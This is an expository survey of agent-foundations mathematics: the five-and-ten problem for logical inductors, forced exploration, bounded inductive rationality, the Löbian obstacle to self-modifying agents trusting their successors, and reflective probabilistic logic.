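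A reader of Garrabrant's post suggested bankrupting the troublesome trader by adding wealthy traders who bet that each action has at least some minimum probability. The reply was that this can't work, because a cancelled contract costs nothing, whatever probability the market had assigned to its condition. The troublesome trader loses money only if the agent actually takes the ten dollars.

### How far the failure goes

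One commenter on the post doubted that the example showed a deep problem, because agents with a halting oracle can handle five-and-ten even without an explicit chicken rule. The commenter concluded that the trouble lies in "the approximation, not the thing being approximated". On this view, it would fade as the inductor came closer to an ideal reasoner.

A reply under the same post largely grants this for the bare problem. It proposes a logical inductor that gives probability 1 to whatever has been proved and is propositionally consistent, meaning that its prices obey the rules for "and", "or" and "not". Once the theorem-prover has output "if the agent takes the ten, it gets ten dollars", the inductor gives probability exactly 0 to taking the ten and getting anything else. The probability of getting ten dollars, conditional on taking the ten, is then exactly 1 however unlikely the agent is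 to take it, so the rich trader has no small error to use.

The remaining case is when the probability of taking the ten is 0, which makes the ratio 0/0. *Logical Induction* then sets every conditional probability to 1, as a convenience. For this agent, the convention works like a hidden chicken rule, because an action that the inductor has ruled out gets the best possible payoff.

According to the same reply, the bare problem was only meant to illustrate decisions where the agent can't prove what each action leads to and must generalise from experience. Suppose an envelope replaces the ten-dollar bill, and a computation too long to finish in time determines whether it holds ten dollars or nothing. The theorem-prover works out each result later, and the traders learn that the envelope is full on 99 days in 100. A rich trader can still bet that it is empty on exactly the days the agent takes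 it. No proof arrives in time to refute this, and experience can't refute it because the agent never takes the envelope.

A forum post from February 2018 attacks Garrabrant's construction in a different way, based on how the standard algorithm enforces a trader's budget. Before each trade, the algorithm checks every assignment of truth values that the theorems proved so far allow. If the trade would push the trader's losses past its budget under any of them, the algorithm shrinks the trade. If the trade loses nothing under any of them, the algorithm leaves it as it is, however large it is.

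Suppose the theorem-prover outputs "if the agent takes the ten, it gets ten dollars" before the agent chooses, while a share in the sentence still costs 98.02 cents. A share is worth a dollar under every remaining assignment, so a trader with a budget of one dollar may order a billion shares. The rich trader can't offset an order that large with $1,000. The price rises to almost exactly a dollar, the estimate for the ten rises with it, and the agent takes the ten. The proof that the rich trader can hold the estimate down forever therefore has a gap, because it assumes that a trader's wealth limits how far the trader can move prices.

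The loophole also works in the other direction. Let T be the sentence "if the agent takes the ten today, it gets nothing", and suppose the theorem-prover outputs T first. A small trader can then bet on T without limit, which drives the estimate for the ten to nearly zero. The agent takes the five, and T is true because its "if" part is false. So T is true if it is proved early enough, which is the kind of premise that Löb's theorem needs. A spurious proof could therefore mislead even an agent that never searches for proofs.

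The post's author strongly suspects, but does not prove, that one could steer any given logical inductor towards either the five or the ten by choosing the order in which the theorem-prover outputs its theorems. Benson-Tilsen found the same sensitivity to order in proof searches. The order also matters to the earlier reply, because an inductor that gives probability 1 to whatever has been proved is safe only if the natural proof about the ten arrives in time.

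So a logical inductor that settles on the five in the bare problem may not exist. The envelope version doesn't depend on whether one exists. In that version, no proof about the payoff arrives before the choice, so the small traders have no risk-free bet, and the lack of feedback is enough to cause the failure.

### Forced exploration

If the rich trader survives because the agent never takes the ten, the obvious repair is to make the agent take it now and then. Garrabrant's version of forced exploration adds two lines, with ε standing for a small number such as 1%:

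```
Agent on day n:
    if P(Agent takes 5) < ε:   return 5
    if P(Agent takes 10) < ε:  return 10
    if E(payoff | Agent takes 5) > E(payoff | Agent takes 10):
        return 5
    return 10
```

This is the chicken rule with a threshold in place of a proof. When its estimates favour the five, the agent takes the ten exactly when the price of "the agent takes the ten today" is below 1 cent. Like the price of "my price today is below 50 cents", this price settles too close to its threshold for traders to predict which side it will fall on. Neither buyers nor sellers can profit at that price, so the agent takes the ten on about one day in a hundred. Those days look random to the traders, although the agent tosses no coins.

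The first forced ten costs the rich trader $198, which goes to the traders on the other side. They now have $200, and the rich trader has $802. At 1 cent a contract they could buy 20,000 contracts, but the rich trader can cover only about 800, so it has to let the price rise to around 20 cents. If both sides stake everything at that price, the second forced ten bankrupts the rich trader. The estimate for the ten can then rise to its true value, and the agent takes the ten except when the rule forces a five.

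The formal guarantee is that the lower density of fives is at most ε, so the share of fives keeps returning to about ε or less but might rise above ε in between. This is slightly weaker than "the agent takes the five at most 1% of the time". The calibration theorems in *Logical Induction* have a similar form. In general they guarantee only that prices and frequencies agree repeatedly, with lasting agreement when the frequencies converge or the traders quickly learn how earlier cases turned out.

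Exploration costs little when the worse action loses five dollars. But an agent that makes a thousand decisions, each with one disastrous option, would choose the disastrous option about ten times at ε = 1%, even if its estimates of those options were perfect. A smaller ε makes disasters rarer but slows learning in proportion. The rule applies equally to actions the agent has dismissed wrongly and those it has dismissed for good reason.

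### When the payoff depends on being predicted

Garrabrant considers a different drawback of the exploration rule more serious. The agent can take an action either because it looks best or because the rule forces it, and the results may differ between the two cases. If the agent normally avoids an action, all its data about that action come from the times it was forced.

He illustrates this with a bonus for being predicted to take the five. The agent gets the bill it takes, plus $100 multiplied by the probability that the logical inductor gave to its taking the five. With ε = 1%, the payoffs are as follows:

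| What the agent usually does | Probability given to the five | Payoff if it takes the five | Payoff if it takes the ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the five | 99% | $104 | $109 |
| Takes the ten | 1% | $6 | $11 |

An agent that usually takes the five gets $104 on a normal day. On the rare days when the rule forces it to take the ten, it gets $109, because the prediction doesn't account for the exploration. It learns that the ten is worth $5 more and starts to take it. The predictions then adjust, the bonus disappears, and the agent ends up with $11 a day. Its data still show that the ten is worth $5 more, since a forced five brings only $6.

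This is close to Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor fills a large box with money only if it predicts that the player will decline a smaller sum. Newcomb's predictor usually knows more than the player, but here the predictor is the agent's own logical inductor. On any single day the agent's reasoning is hard to fault, since the prediction is fixed by the time it acts and taking the ten does bring $5 more. It loses because its habit determines the predictions, and it learns from exploration only what happens when it departs from the habit for a day.

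Bell, Linsefors and colleagues found a similar limit in ordinary reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards which actions to prefer. They studied algorithms that learn a value for each action, in environments that can respond to the agent's policy as well as to its action. Such an algorithm can converge only to a ratifiable policy, meaning one that picks only actions that are best given that the agent follows that policy. In the table, usually taking the five is not ratifiable, because taking the ten then pays $109 and taking the five pays $104. Usually taking the ten is ratifiable, because taking the ten then pays $11 and taking the five pays $6. The poor outcome is therefore not specific to logical inductors.

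The same thing happens in a Prisoner's Dilemma, with the payoffs of the previous section, against an opponent of similar ability who tries to imitate the agent. Suppose both start by cooperating. When the rule forces the agent to defect, the imitator doesn't foresee it and cooperates, so the agent gets 3 instead of 2. The agent learns to defect, the imitator learns to predict defection, and both end up with 1. From then on, the agent gets 0 whenever the rule forces it to cooperate, which seems to confirm that defecting was right. The agent never finds out that its opponent's behaviour follows its own, because exploration breaks that connection.

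If the predictor could foresee each exploration step, a forced five in the bonus game would pay $105 and a forced ten only $10, so the agent would learn to take the five. But the exploration in Garrabrant's rule is unpredictable to anyone with the same abilities as the agent, and nothing in the rule can change how the predictor treats it.

### Testing promises

In *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023) take a new approach that doesn't define what reward an untaken option would have brought. Their agent faces a sequence of decisions. Each time, it picks an option, estimates the reward it will get, and receives a reward between 0 and 1.

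The agent learns from a set of hypotheses, such as all those that a computer can evaluate within some time limit. In each round, a hypothesis recommends an option and promises a reward. Testing a hypothesis means doing what it recommends and comparing the reward with the promise. A boundedly rational inductive agent has to meet two conditions:

1. Its estimates do not, on average and in the long run, exceed the rewards it gets.
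2. If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's own estimate infinitely often, the agent must have good reason to keep turning it down. It must test the hypothesis again and again, and the total of rewards minus promises over those tests must fall without limit.

Suppose such an agent always took the five and estimated 0.5. The hypothesis "take the ten" has a promise of 1, which exceeds the agent's estimate in every round, so the agent has to test it. Each test yields a reward of exactly 1, so the total shortfall stays at zero and the agent has no grounds to reject the hypothesis. By the second condition, the agent can reject it only finitely often, so its estimate must eventually stay at 1. By the first condition, its average reward must then approach 1 too, which requires taking the ten in all but a vanishing share of rounds.

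This is a case of a general theorem. Suppose every round has an option that pays at least a certain amount whenever the agent takes it, and an efficient hypothesis can identify both the option and the amount. Then the agent's long-run average reward is at least the average of those amounts. The rich trader has no counterpart in this theory. A hypothesis can get its own recommendation tested by predicting a high reward, but it cannot lower the estimate for an option that another hypothesis recommends. The best-first agent of the previous section, which looks for proofs of good outcomes first, avoids the five for a similar reason.

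Oesterheld and colleagues show how to build such an agent with an auction. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, or all its wealth if that is less. The agent follows the highest bidder and adopts the winning bid as its own estimate. The winner pays its bid and collects the reward. A hypothesis that promises too much loses money and can no longer bid high, while one whose promises are accurate breaks even. Each hypothesis also receives a small allowance every round. Its allowances add up to infinity over time, so even a bankrupt hypothesis can eventually bid high again, but the total paid to all hypotheses per round shrinks towards zero.

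The allowance strongly affects how soon a good hypothesis is tested. In one of the paper's examples, hypothesis number i receives 1/(n·i²) in round n. Suppose hypothesis 1 recommends the five and promises 0.5, hypothesis 10 recommends the ten and promises 1, and there are no other bidders. Hypothesis 10 must accumulate more than 0.5 before it can win, which takes about 3 × 10²¹ rounds. If the allowance is 1/(√n·i²) instead, which the paper's conditions also permit, it takes fewer than 700. The larger allowance also leads to many more tests of bad hypotheses. The theorem holds in both cases because it concerns only the long run.

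The agent also has to use more computing time than the hypotheses it learns from. If a hypothesis could compute the agent's choice in advance, it could always recommend a different option and predict the maximum reward for it, so the agent would never test the hypothesis.

### The exploration that remains

The tests are still a form of exploration, but they don't need to be random. Oesterheld and colleagues agree with Garrabrant that a theory of rational choice shouldn't require agents to randomise. They also object to judging an agent by its regret, which is how much more it would have got from the best option. In one version of Newcomb's problem, the first option pays 1/4 + p/2, where p is the probability that the agent takes it, and the second always pays p/4 more. An agent that always takes the first option earns 3/4 and has a regret of 1/4. An agent that always takes the second has no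 regret but earns only 1/4, the lowest possible reward.

Promises also help with unrepresentative data. Suppose the agent chooses a number from a list and receives it as its reward. One policy always takes the largest number. A worse policy takes the smallest number above 1/2 if there is one, and otherwise the largest. If the agent tests the first policy only on lists without any number above 1/2, and the second only on lists that have one, the worse policy will have the higher average reward. An agent that compares each reward with the promise for that round isn't misled by these averages, because the first policy can promise the largest number on the list and always earn it.

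In Newcomb's problem, these agents learn to leave the smaller sum, as evidential decision theory also recommends. The guarantee applies because an accurate predictor always rewards that choice, even when the choice is a test. In Garrabrant's bonus game, the reward depends on a probability that may not reflect today's test. Taking the five then guarantees only $5, while taking the ten guarantees $10, so under the theorem the agent is guaranteed no more than $10. The new theory doesn't solve that game unless the predictor can foresee the tests.

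The Prisoner's Dilemma shows the same dependence. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that two of their agents can settle into cooperation, even though each cares only about the current round. In their construction, whenever one player tests an action, the other responds in the way that hurts the tester most. A player that tests defection therefore meets defection and gets 1 instead of 3, so the hypothesis that predicts a large reward for defecting fails its tests. With Garrabrant's imitator, the opponent did not anticipate the test, and the same hypothesis passed. But the theorem shows only that cooperation is possible. Two such agents may also end up defecting, and the theory guarantees each of them no more than the 1 it could secure on its own.

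Exploration also remains dangerous, although the agent doesn't have to try an action merely because it hasn't taken it for a while. If a hypothesis keeps predicting a high reward for drinking from an unmarked bottle, the agent has to keep testing it at longer and longer intervals, no matter how badly the earlier tests went. This is acceptable in the mathematical setting because the worst reward is 0 and another round always follows. An agent that can die might not get another round, so it would need some way to judge the bottle without drinking from it.

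## Trusting a successor: an agent that needs proof

Fallenstein observed that an agent avoids the five-and-ten problem if it takes any action it can prove is good enough, without comparing actions. Such an agent has a different problem when it can build another agent. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described this problem in a 2013 MIRI paper, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*. They wanted to model a program that writes a slightly better version of itself, which then does the same, and so on. They say an agent "tiles" if it approves building agents much like itself, by analogy with identical tiles covering a floor.

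In the simplest version of the model, an agent called the builder has a goal and takes an action only if it has proved that the action is safe, meaning that it will either achieve the goal or change nothing that matters. The successor follows the same rule. The builder can read the successor's code, and the world is deterministic, which rules out bugs and bad luck.

The builder can't list the successor's future actions and check each one. If it could, it would already have done the successor's thinking and would have little reason to build the successor. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff call this the Vingean principle, after the novelist Vernor Vinge. The builder therefore needs a general argument that covers every action the successor might take.

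### Where the approval fails

Suppose the builder and the successor both reason in PA.

1. From the successor's code, the builder proves: "If the successor takes an action, then PA proves that the action is safe."
2. Before it may build the successor, the builder has to prove: "If the successor takes an action, then the action is safe."
3. To get from one to the other, it needs "if PA proves that this action is safe, then it is safe", for every action the successor might take. This has the form □P → P.
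4. By Löb's theorem, PA proves □P → P only if PA proves P. So the builder can fill the gap for an action only if PA already proves, without any appeal to the successor's reasoning, that the action is safe.

This is the Löbian obstacle. The builder knows exactly how careful the successor will be but still can't conclude that the successor's actions will be safe.

We can't solve the trust problem by giving both agents a new axiom for every sentence P, "if this system proves P, then P", where "this system" includes the new axioms. The system would then prove □P → P for every P, so by Löb's theorem it would prove every P, including 0 = 1 and the claim that any given action is safe. The builder would therefore approve every successor, including harmful ones.

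If the successor hands over a finished proof, the builder can check each line and accept the conclusion, but it can't accept in advance that all the successor's proofs will have true conclusions. It can't accept this about its own future proofs either, so an agent that merely leaves itself running until tomorrow has the same problem.

Loosening the standard of safety can make things worse by letting every action pass. Suppose we call an action "acceptable" if it is safe or if PA proves that it is acceptable. PA can then prove, directly from the definition, that if an action is provably acceptable, it is acceptable. By Löb's theorem, PA therefore proves that every action is acceptable, without needing a proof that any of them is safe. PA proves the sentence "this sentence is provable" for the same reason.

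### Each agent trusts less than its builder

The builder can approve a successor that uses a weaker proof system. Let PA₁ be PA plus the assumption that whatever PA proves is true, let PA₂ be PA₁ plus the assumption that whatever PA₁ proves is true, and so on. A builder that reasons in PA₃ can approve a successor that reasons in PA₂. That successor can approve one that reasons in PA₁, which can approve one that reasons in PA. The fourth agent can't approve a copy of itself, and the chain ends there.

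If the first agent starts from PA₁₀₀₀ instead, the chain has 1,001 agents. If it starts from a system that contains all of PA₁, PA₂, PA₃ and so on, it can approve a successor in any one of them, but it has to pick one, and from there the chain is finite. Extending the numbering with infinite ordinals doesn't help either, because every descending sequence of ordinals ends.

The later agents are also worse at mathematics, which is odd for a model of self-improvement. In the hydra game, Hercules cuts heads off a branching monster that grows new ones after each cut. PA can prove that Hercules wins against hydras of any particular height, but not that he wins against hydras of every height. PA₁ can prove the general claim, because PA proves that each height has its own PA proof, and PA₁ adds that those proofs are right. So a builder in PA₁ can prove that a program simulating the game always stops,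 but its successor in PA can't.

### Two technical escapes

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found ways to continue the chain forever. One of them uses an endless sequence of systems, T₀, T₁, T₂ and so on, in which each system includes the assumption that whatever the next one proves is true. An agent that reasons with T₀ builds one that reasons with T₁, and because the sequence has no last system, every agent can build a successor it trusts.

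In its plain form this is inconsistent. The systems all have the same shape, so raising every index by one turns a proof in T₀ into a proof in T₁. T₀ is strong enough to prove this, so it proves that if T₀ proves P, then T₁ proves P. It already assumes that if T₁ proves P, then P is true. T₀ therefore proves that if T₀ proves P, then P is true, and by Löb's theorem it can then prove every statement.

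The repair attaches a condition to each assumption. In Tₙ, the assumption becomes "If the number n does not encode a proof of a contradiction in ZF, then whatever Tₙ₊₁ proves is true." ZF is the standard axiom system for set theory and is much stronger than PA. For any given n, PA can settle whether the condition holds by a finite check, and if ZF is consistent, it always holds. Each agent can therefore approve the next. But PA can't prove that the condition holds for all n, since that would amount to proving ZF consistent. T₀ can therefore no longer prove that raising the indices always works, so the earlier derivation of a contradiction fails.

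To show that T₀ is consistent, suppose it contained a contradiction. The contradiction would have to come from one of T₀'s conditional assumptions, which means that T₁ proves something false. T₁'s false theorem would have to come from T₂ in the same way, and so on without end, so the condition would have to hold for every n. A system slightly stronger than PA can formalize this reasoning, so given a contradiction in T₀, it could prove that ZF is consistent, which it is too weak to do.

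So every agent can approve a successor, and none is weaker than PA. The drawback is that T₀ proves that ZF is inconsistent. T₀ proves that if the condition held for every n, T₀ would trust itself and therefore be inconsistent, so it also proves that the condition fails for some n. If ZF is consistent, the condition holds for every ordinary number, and the axioms of T₀ hold only in structures with nonstandard numbers. An agent using T₀ would then never find the contradiction in set theory that it is certain exists.

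The other way around the problem, parametric polymorphism, gives every agent the same system. The system contains an extra symbol, κ, which stands for some natural number that the axioms don't specify. The new axioms state that if κ is greater than 0, then whatever the system proves about κ is true of κ − 1. If the successor has to prove that its actions are safe for κ steps, the builder can conclude that they are safe for κ − 1 steps, provided κ is greater than 0. With some care, this is enough for the builder to approve the successor.

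These axioms are consistent. When κ is 0, they require nothing. If they hold when κ is n, then everything provable from them also holds when κ is n, which is what they require when κ is n + 1. So they hold for any value of κ. The system can't prove that κ is greater than 0. If it could, it would prove, for any sentence that doesn't mention κ, that if the sentence is provable then it is true, and by Löb's theorem the system would be inconsistent.

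From outside, we can make κ as large as we like and conclude that the agents are safe for any number of steps. It is much harder to see what κ would mean to the agent, or what believing an axiom about κ would involve. The construction looks much like the finite chain with its length unspecified.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff offered both constructions as technical demonstrations that agents of this type can tile, but regarded the underlying puzzle as only partly solved. They didn't think a rational agent would believe set theory is inconsistent, or that its confidence in itself should depend on an unexplained number.

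### Objections from practice

Soon after the paper appeared, a graduate student in machine learning argued on a forum that the obstacle was a strange place to start. The student said that people predict their own behaviour fairly well without proving their reasoning sound, and asked why a machine should be different.

One reply was that the human ability is itself unexplained. No formal framework yet captured the thought "my decisions are good because my beliefs correspond to reality", so how people manage it was still an interesting question. The defender of the research also thought that ordinary human judgment couldn't be reliable enough for an agent that modifies itself many times, and that formal proof was the only known method that might be. For example, a computer emulation of a human brain might try to make itself far more intelligent through billions of small changes. If each change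 had a one-in-a-million chance of damaging its values, a billion changes would cause about a thousand such errors.

The critic agreed that this was roughly where they differed. He expected some more human-like kind of reasoning to be safe enough. The reply gives a good reason to want very high confidence, but it doesn't show that only proof can provide it, and its author granted that another way might be found.

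The critic also pointed out that programmers routinely prove facts about programs, even though no method works for all programs. A self-modifying system could choose successors that are easy to analyse, or accept only changes that come with a proof of safety.

The builder already accepts only changes that it can prove safe. It can't approve even an exact copy of itself, so the obstacle isn't that some programs are too tangled to analyse. Requiring successors to be easy to analyse is a better suggestion, but it limits how far they can surpass the builder. The first agent in a long series can't study the design of the millionth, which will use principles that the first doesn't understand. It has to rely on the general argument that a careful agent builds only careful agents, and Löb's theorem blocks that argument.

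A commenter illustrated the point with a robot arm that bakes cakes in a box. The box also holds a red button that kills a puppy, and a safety module vetoes any plan with a real chance of pressing the button. Suppose the robot proposes to replace one sorting routine in its code with a faster one that provably gives the same output. The module can approve the change if it only has to show that the new program is no more dangerous than the old one. A module that requires outright proof of safety has to reject the change, but it would also have to reject leaving the old program in place. Comparing the two programs stops helping when the change is meant to produce plans that the old program would never have found.

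The theoretical limit that the critic had in mind is real. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) proves a newer, related limit. No checker that always finishes can approve all real improvements and nothing else, because a proposed update can run the checker on itself and then do the opposite of what was approved. That result concerns arbitrary updates, whereas the Löbian obstacle arises for a single successor whose code the builder understands completely.

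### Trust without a proof of soundness

A 2021 forum post disputes what trust means in this set-up. Any agent that applies a logic to the world already assumes that the logic's proofs hold there, and the logic can't supply that assumption. For example, a chess program that lacks the rule for castling can reason flawlessly from its other rules and still be wrong about the game. The post argues that the assumption covers every proof in the same logic, whoever finds it. The builder relies on its own PA proofs without having proved PA sound, so it can rely on the successor's PA proofs in the same way.

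A commenter asked what the agent would do differently. If the assumption becomes an axiom, the builder reasons in PA₁ and can approve only successors in PA, so the chain of successors is finite again. If it stays outside the axioms, the builder still can't prove that the successor is safe, and it acts only on what it can prove. The poster replied that the reasoning doesn't have to change, and that a definition of trust under which an agent can't trust itself is a bad definition. The commenter later admitted to having been too stubborn about the definition, and noted that the original paper says only that Löb's theorem naively seems to be an obstacle.

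A reader of the 2013 paper suggested another approach, which is to write the trust directly into the rule for acting. An agent may take an action if it has proved the action safe, or if the action is to build an agent that provably follows this same rule. Such agents can build copies of themselves forever, and if PA is sound, everything they do apart from building is safe. But the builder approves its successor because the designer made an exception for that kind of successor, not because it has worked out that the successor will serve the goal. It has no way to judge a successor with a slightly different rule or a better proof system, and the model was meant to study agents that improve. So the objection is right that Löb's theorem doesn't stop anyone from building agents that reproduce safely, but the theorem does stop those agents from deriving, in their own proof system, that reproducing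 is a good idea.

### Logics of belief that avoid Löb's theorem

Ahrenbach (2024), in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, looks for a notion of belief to which Löb's theorem doesn't apply. Logicians often assume that a rational agent believes every theorem of the logic, believes what follows from its beliefs, and, when it believes something, also believes that it believes it. These assumptions match the three facts about the box in the proof of Löb's theorem. If the agent can also form sentences about its own beliefs, Löb's theorem holds for belief as well as for proof.

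This makes the standard logics inconsistent, because they add an axiom that the agent never believes a contradiction. That axiom is equivalent to "if the agent believes 0 = 1, then 0 = 1". The agent believes the axioms, so it believes this sentence too. By Löb's theorem, it then believes 0 = 1, which contradicts the axiom.

Ahrenbach solves this by dropping the principle that when an agent believes something, it also believes that it believes it. He instead requires that the agent believe something only if, as far as it can tell, it might know it. In the resulting logic, an agent can believe "if I believe P, then P is true" without believing P, a modest kind of self-trust that is impossible in PA.

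The repair is not enough for knowledge, which in Ahrenbach's logics has to be true. Let N be the sentence "the agent does not know N". If the agent knew N, then N would be true, and the agent would not know it. So the agent does not know N. This proves N, and the agent knows every theorem, so it does know N, which is a contradiction. The argument is a version of the knower paradox, which logicians have discussed since the 1960s, and it doesn't use the principle that Ahrenbach drops. It doesn't work for belief, because beliefs can be false. His logics avoid the contradiction only if the agent can't form the sentence N, although he argues that a realistic agent has to be able to form such sentences.

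Even the part about belief helps the builder little. When PA proves something, PA can also verify that the proof is correct, so an agent whose beliefs are the theorems of PA can't give up the principle. To do so, it would need beliefs of another kind and a rule for acting on them. Ahrenbach gives no such rule and leaves open whether his agents would cooperate in a Prisoner's Dilemma.

Of the recent limits on certified trust, the one in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* (Panigrahy and Sharan, 2025) is closest to the Löbian obstacle. It concerns a system that never makes a false claim but may decline to answer, and a program that loops forever if the system declares that the program will stop, and stops otherwise. The system can't declare this without being wrong, so the program stops. People who assume that the system is accurate can prove this in a few lines, but the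 system can never give the answer. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) accepts that a self-improving system can't fully certify its successor, and requires only approximate trust over a limited number of steps.

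## Trusting one's own later beliefs: probabilities in place of proof

The builder in the previous section could not infer "this action is safe" from "the successor has proved this action safe". A reasoner with probabilities might instead hold that an action is probably safe, given that its later self will think so after more work. People often trust themselves in this way. A mathematician halfway through a hard problem expects next week's opinion to be better than today's, and *Logical Induction* lists this expectation among the marks of a good reasoner.

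We can test whether Löb's theorem also blocks this weaker trust by replacing "provable" with "has probability at least 1 − a", for some small number a, and rechecking the theorem's proof. This requires a reasoner that assigns probabilities to sentences about its own probabilities.

### Knowing one's own probabilities

Tarski showed in 1936 that no language rich enough for arithmetic can define truth for its own sentences, because it could then express the liar paradox. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) announced a partial way around this, found by Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász. A language can contain a symbol for a reasoner's probabilities, and the reasoner can be very nearly right about those probabilities.

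The reasoner is logically omniscient. Its probability function, Pr, is coherent, so it assigns probability 1 to every theorem and 0 to every contradiction. Because the language has a symbol for Pr, the reasoner also assigns probabilities to sentences such as "the probability of Goldbach's conjecture is above 90%".

We might want the reasoner to know its own probabilities exactly, so that it is always right, and certain, about whether Pr(A) lies between two given numbers. No coherent probability function can do this. A counterexample is the sentence W, "the probability of this sentence is below 30%".

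- If Pr(W) is 20%, the reasoner is certain that it is below 30%. That is W itself, so Pr(W) has to be 100%.
- If Pr(W) is 40%, the reasoner is certain that it is not below 30%, so Pr(W) has to be 0.
- If Pr(W) is exactly 30%, it is still not below 30%, so Pr(W) again has to be 0.

Christiano and colleagues therefore ask for slightly less. Their reflection principle requires, for every sentence A and all rational numbers a and b:

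If a < Pr(A) < b, then Pr("a < Pr(A) < b") = 1.

This still excludes 20% and 40%, but it allows 30%. The reasoner is certain that its probability for W lies between 29.99% and 30.01%, and between any closer bounds around 30%, but it is uncertain whether the probability is below 30%. *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, Yudkowsky's announcement of the result, describes the reasoner as assigning about a 30% chance that the probability is a tiny bit under 30% and a 70% chance that it is a tiny bit over. W states that the probability is below 30%, so the 30% chance of being under matches the reasoner's probability for W.

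A reasoner of this kind assigns probability 1 to some false sentences. Let G be the sentence "the probability of this sentence is below 1". If Pr(G) were below 1, the reasoner would be certain of that, and therefore certain of G, so Pr(G) would be 1, a contradiction. So Pr(G) is 1, and G is false. The reasoner is certain that Pr(G) is above 0.99999, but it is also certain, wrongly, that Pr(G) is below 1.

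The proof that such a function exists uses Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, which generalizes Brouwer's theorem to maps that send each point to a set of points. *Walkthrough of "Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic"* sketches the argument, which maps each coherent function to the set of coherent functions that give probability 1 to every true statement that one of the original function's values lies strictly between two rational numbers. By Kakutani's theorem, some function belongs to its own set, so it gives probability 1 to every true statement of this kind about its own values.

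The argument gives no algorithm for finding this function. No algorithm could compute it exactly, because no computable distribution is coherent, as *Inductive Coherence* (2016) also notes. If the function must also give probability 1 to every truth of arithmetic, we can't even define it in the language of arithmetic. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (2026) derives this from Tarski's theorem that arithmetic can't define its own truth, because a definition of the function would let us define truth as "has probability 1".

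### Where Löb's proof stalls

A forum post from April 2013 reworked Löb's proof for probabilities of this kind. Write □ᵃA for "A has probability at least 1 − a". The three facts about the box then acquire error terms, which can be as small as we like:

- (a) If the system proves A, it proves □ᵃA.
- (b) The system proves □ᵃ(A → B) → (□ᵇA → □ᵃ⁺ᵇB).
- (c) The system proves □ᵃA → □ᶜ□ᵃ⁺ᵇA, provided b is above zero.

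Under condition (b), doubts add up. If "A implies B" has probability at least 99% and A has probability at least 98%, then B has probability at least 97%. Condition (c) replaces "what is provable is provably provable", and its extra b is the margin from the reflection principle. The post assumes these conditions as reasonable and does not derive them from the existence proof.

Suppose the system proves "if Q has probability at least 98%, then Q". A probabilistic version of Löb's theorem would imply that the system proves Q. As in the original proof, we take a self-referential sentence L that is equivalent to "if L has probability at least 99%, then Q".

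1. Suppose that L has probability at least 99.1%.
2. L implies "if L has probability at least 99%, then Q". By (a) and (b), this conditional also has a probability of at least 99.1%, minus a negligible error.
3. By (c), the system is almost certain that L has probability at least 99%.
4. By (b), steps 2 and 3 give Q a probability of about 99.1% or more, which is above 98%.
5. By the assumption about Q, it follows that Q.

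The system has now proved "if L has probability at least 99.1%, then Q". In the original proof, the corresponding conditional is L itself, so the system has proved L, and Q soon follows. Here L requires Q to hold whenever L has probability at least 99%, but the system has proved this only for probabilities of at least 99.1%. We could shrink the gap to a millionth of a percent, but (c) keeps it above zero. If b could be zero, the rest of Löb's proof would work.

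A counterexample in the same post rules out any other proof of the conclusion, a possibility a commenter had raised. Let F be any contradiction. The system proves "not F", so by (a) it proves that "not F" has probability at least 99%. If it also proves that the probabilities of a sentence and its negation add up to 1, it proves that F has probability at most 1%. It therefore refutes "F has probability at least 99%", and since a conditional with a false "if" part is true, it proves "if F has probability at least 99%, then F". A probabilistic Löb's theorem would then require it to prove F, which it has already refuted.

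The counterexample needs a consistent system that satisfies (a) and proves that the probabilities of a sentence and its negation add up to 1, at least approximately. The second assumption has no counterpart in PA. Arithmetic alone prevents a sentence and its negation from both having high probability, but only consistency prevents both from being provable. So although PA proves that "not F" is provable, it can't prove that F is unprovable, because that would amount to proving its own consistency.

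The margin in (c) is not optional. Cieśliński, Horsten and Leitgeb (2024), in *Axioms for Type-Free Subjective Probability*, study probabilities that apply to sentences about those same probabilities, which is what "type-free" means. They show that their basic axioms become inconsistent if we add the exact principle "if A has probability 1, then it has probability 1 that A has probability 1". The proof uses G again:

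1. Suppose G has probability 1. Since G implies "G does not have probability 1", that sentence has probability 1 too.
2. By the exact principle, its opposite, "G has probability 1", also has probability 1. Two opposites can't both have probability 1, so G does not have probability 1.
3. This is what G states. The system has therefore proved G, and by the probability-1 form of (a), G has probability 1 after all.

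Ahrenbach's logics of belief, discussed in the previous section, avoid Löb's theorem by giving up the same principle for belief. With probabilities, it is enough to weaken the principle by an arbitrarily small error. The converse principle, "if 'A has probability 1' has probability 1, then A has probability 1", needs no error term, and Cieśliński and colleagues prove that it is consistent with their axioms.

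### A replacement for the useful side of Löb's theorem

Löb's theorem can also help agents. Two programs that each cooperate when they can prove that the other cooperates will do so, because the theorem turns their mutual dependence into a proof. *Probabilistic Payor Lemma?* notes that this result appeared to be lost along with the obstacle, and looks for a substitute in Payor's lemma:

If the system proves □(□A → A) → A, then it proves A.

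The box can be read as "has a probability above some fixed threshold". □A → A then states that belief in A is reliable, and □(□A → A) expresses trust in that belief. *Comparing Payor & Löb* summarises Löb's theorem as "if you have trust, you have belief". Payor's lemma has a stronger premise, that the system can prove that trust in A implies A.

The proof starts from the fact that A implies □A → A. This makes □A → A at least as probable as A, so □A implies □(□A → A), which by the premise implies A. The system has therefore proved □A → A, so it gives this sentence a high probability, and by the premise again it proves A. No step adds uncertainties together or uses condition (c), so no error builds up that would spoil the result.

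The lemma requires the system to prove that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. It is unclear whether a good theory of self-referential probability can include this rule. Kumar (2023), in *Self-Referential Probabilistic Logic Admits the Payor's Lemma*, tried to derive it in Christiano's logic by treating "has probability 1" and "is provable" as interchangeable. Abram Demski objected that they aren't interchangeable, because G has probability 1 without being true or provable. Kumar later called the post's framing somewhat confused but stood by some of its core intuitions. The probabilistic version of cooperation therefore still lacks a secure foundation.

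### Being right about oneself and believing it

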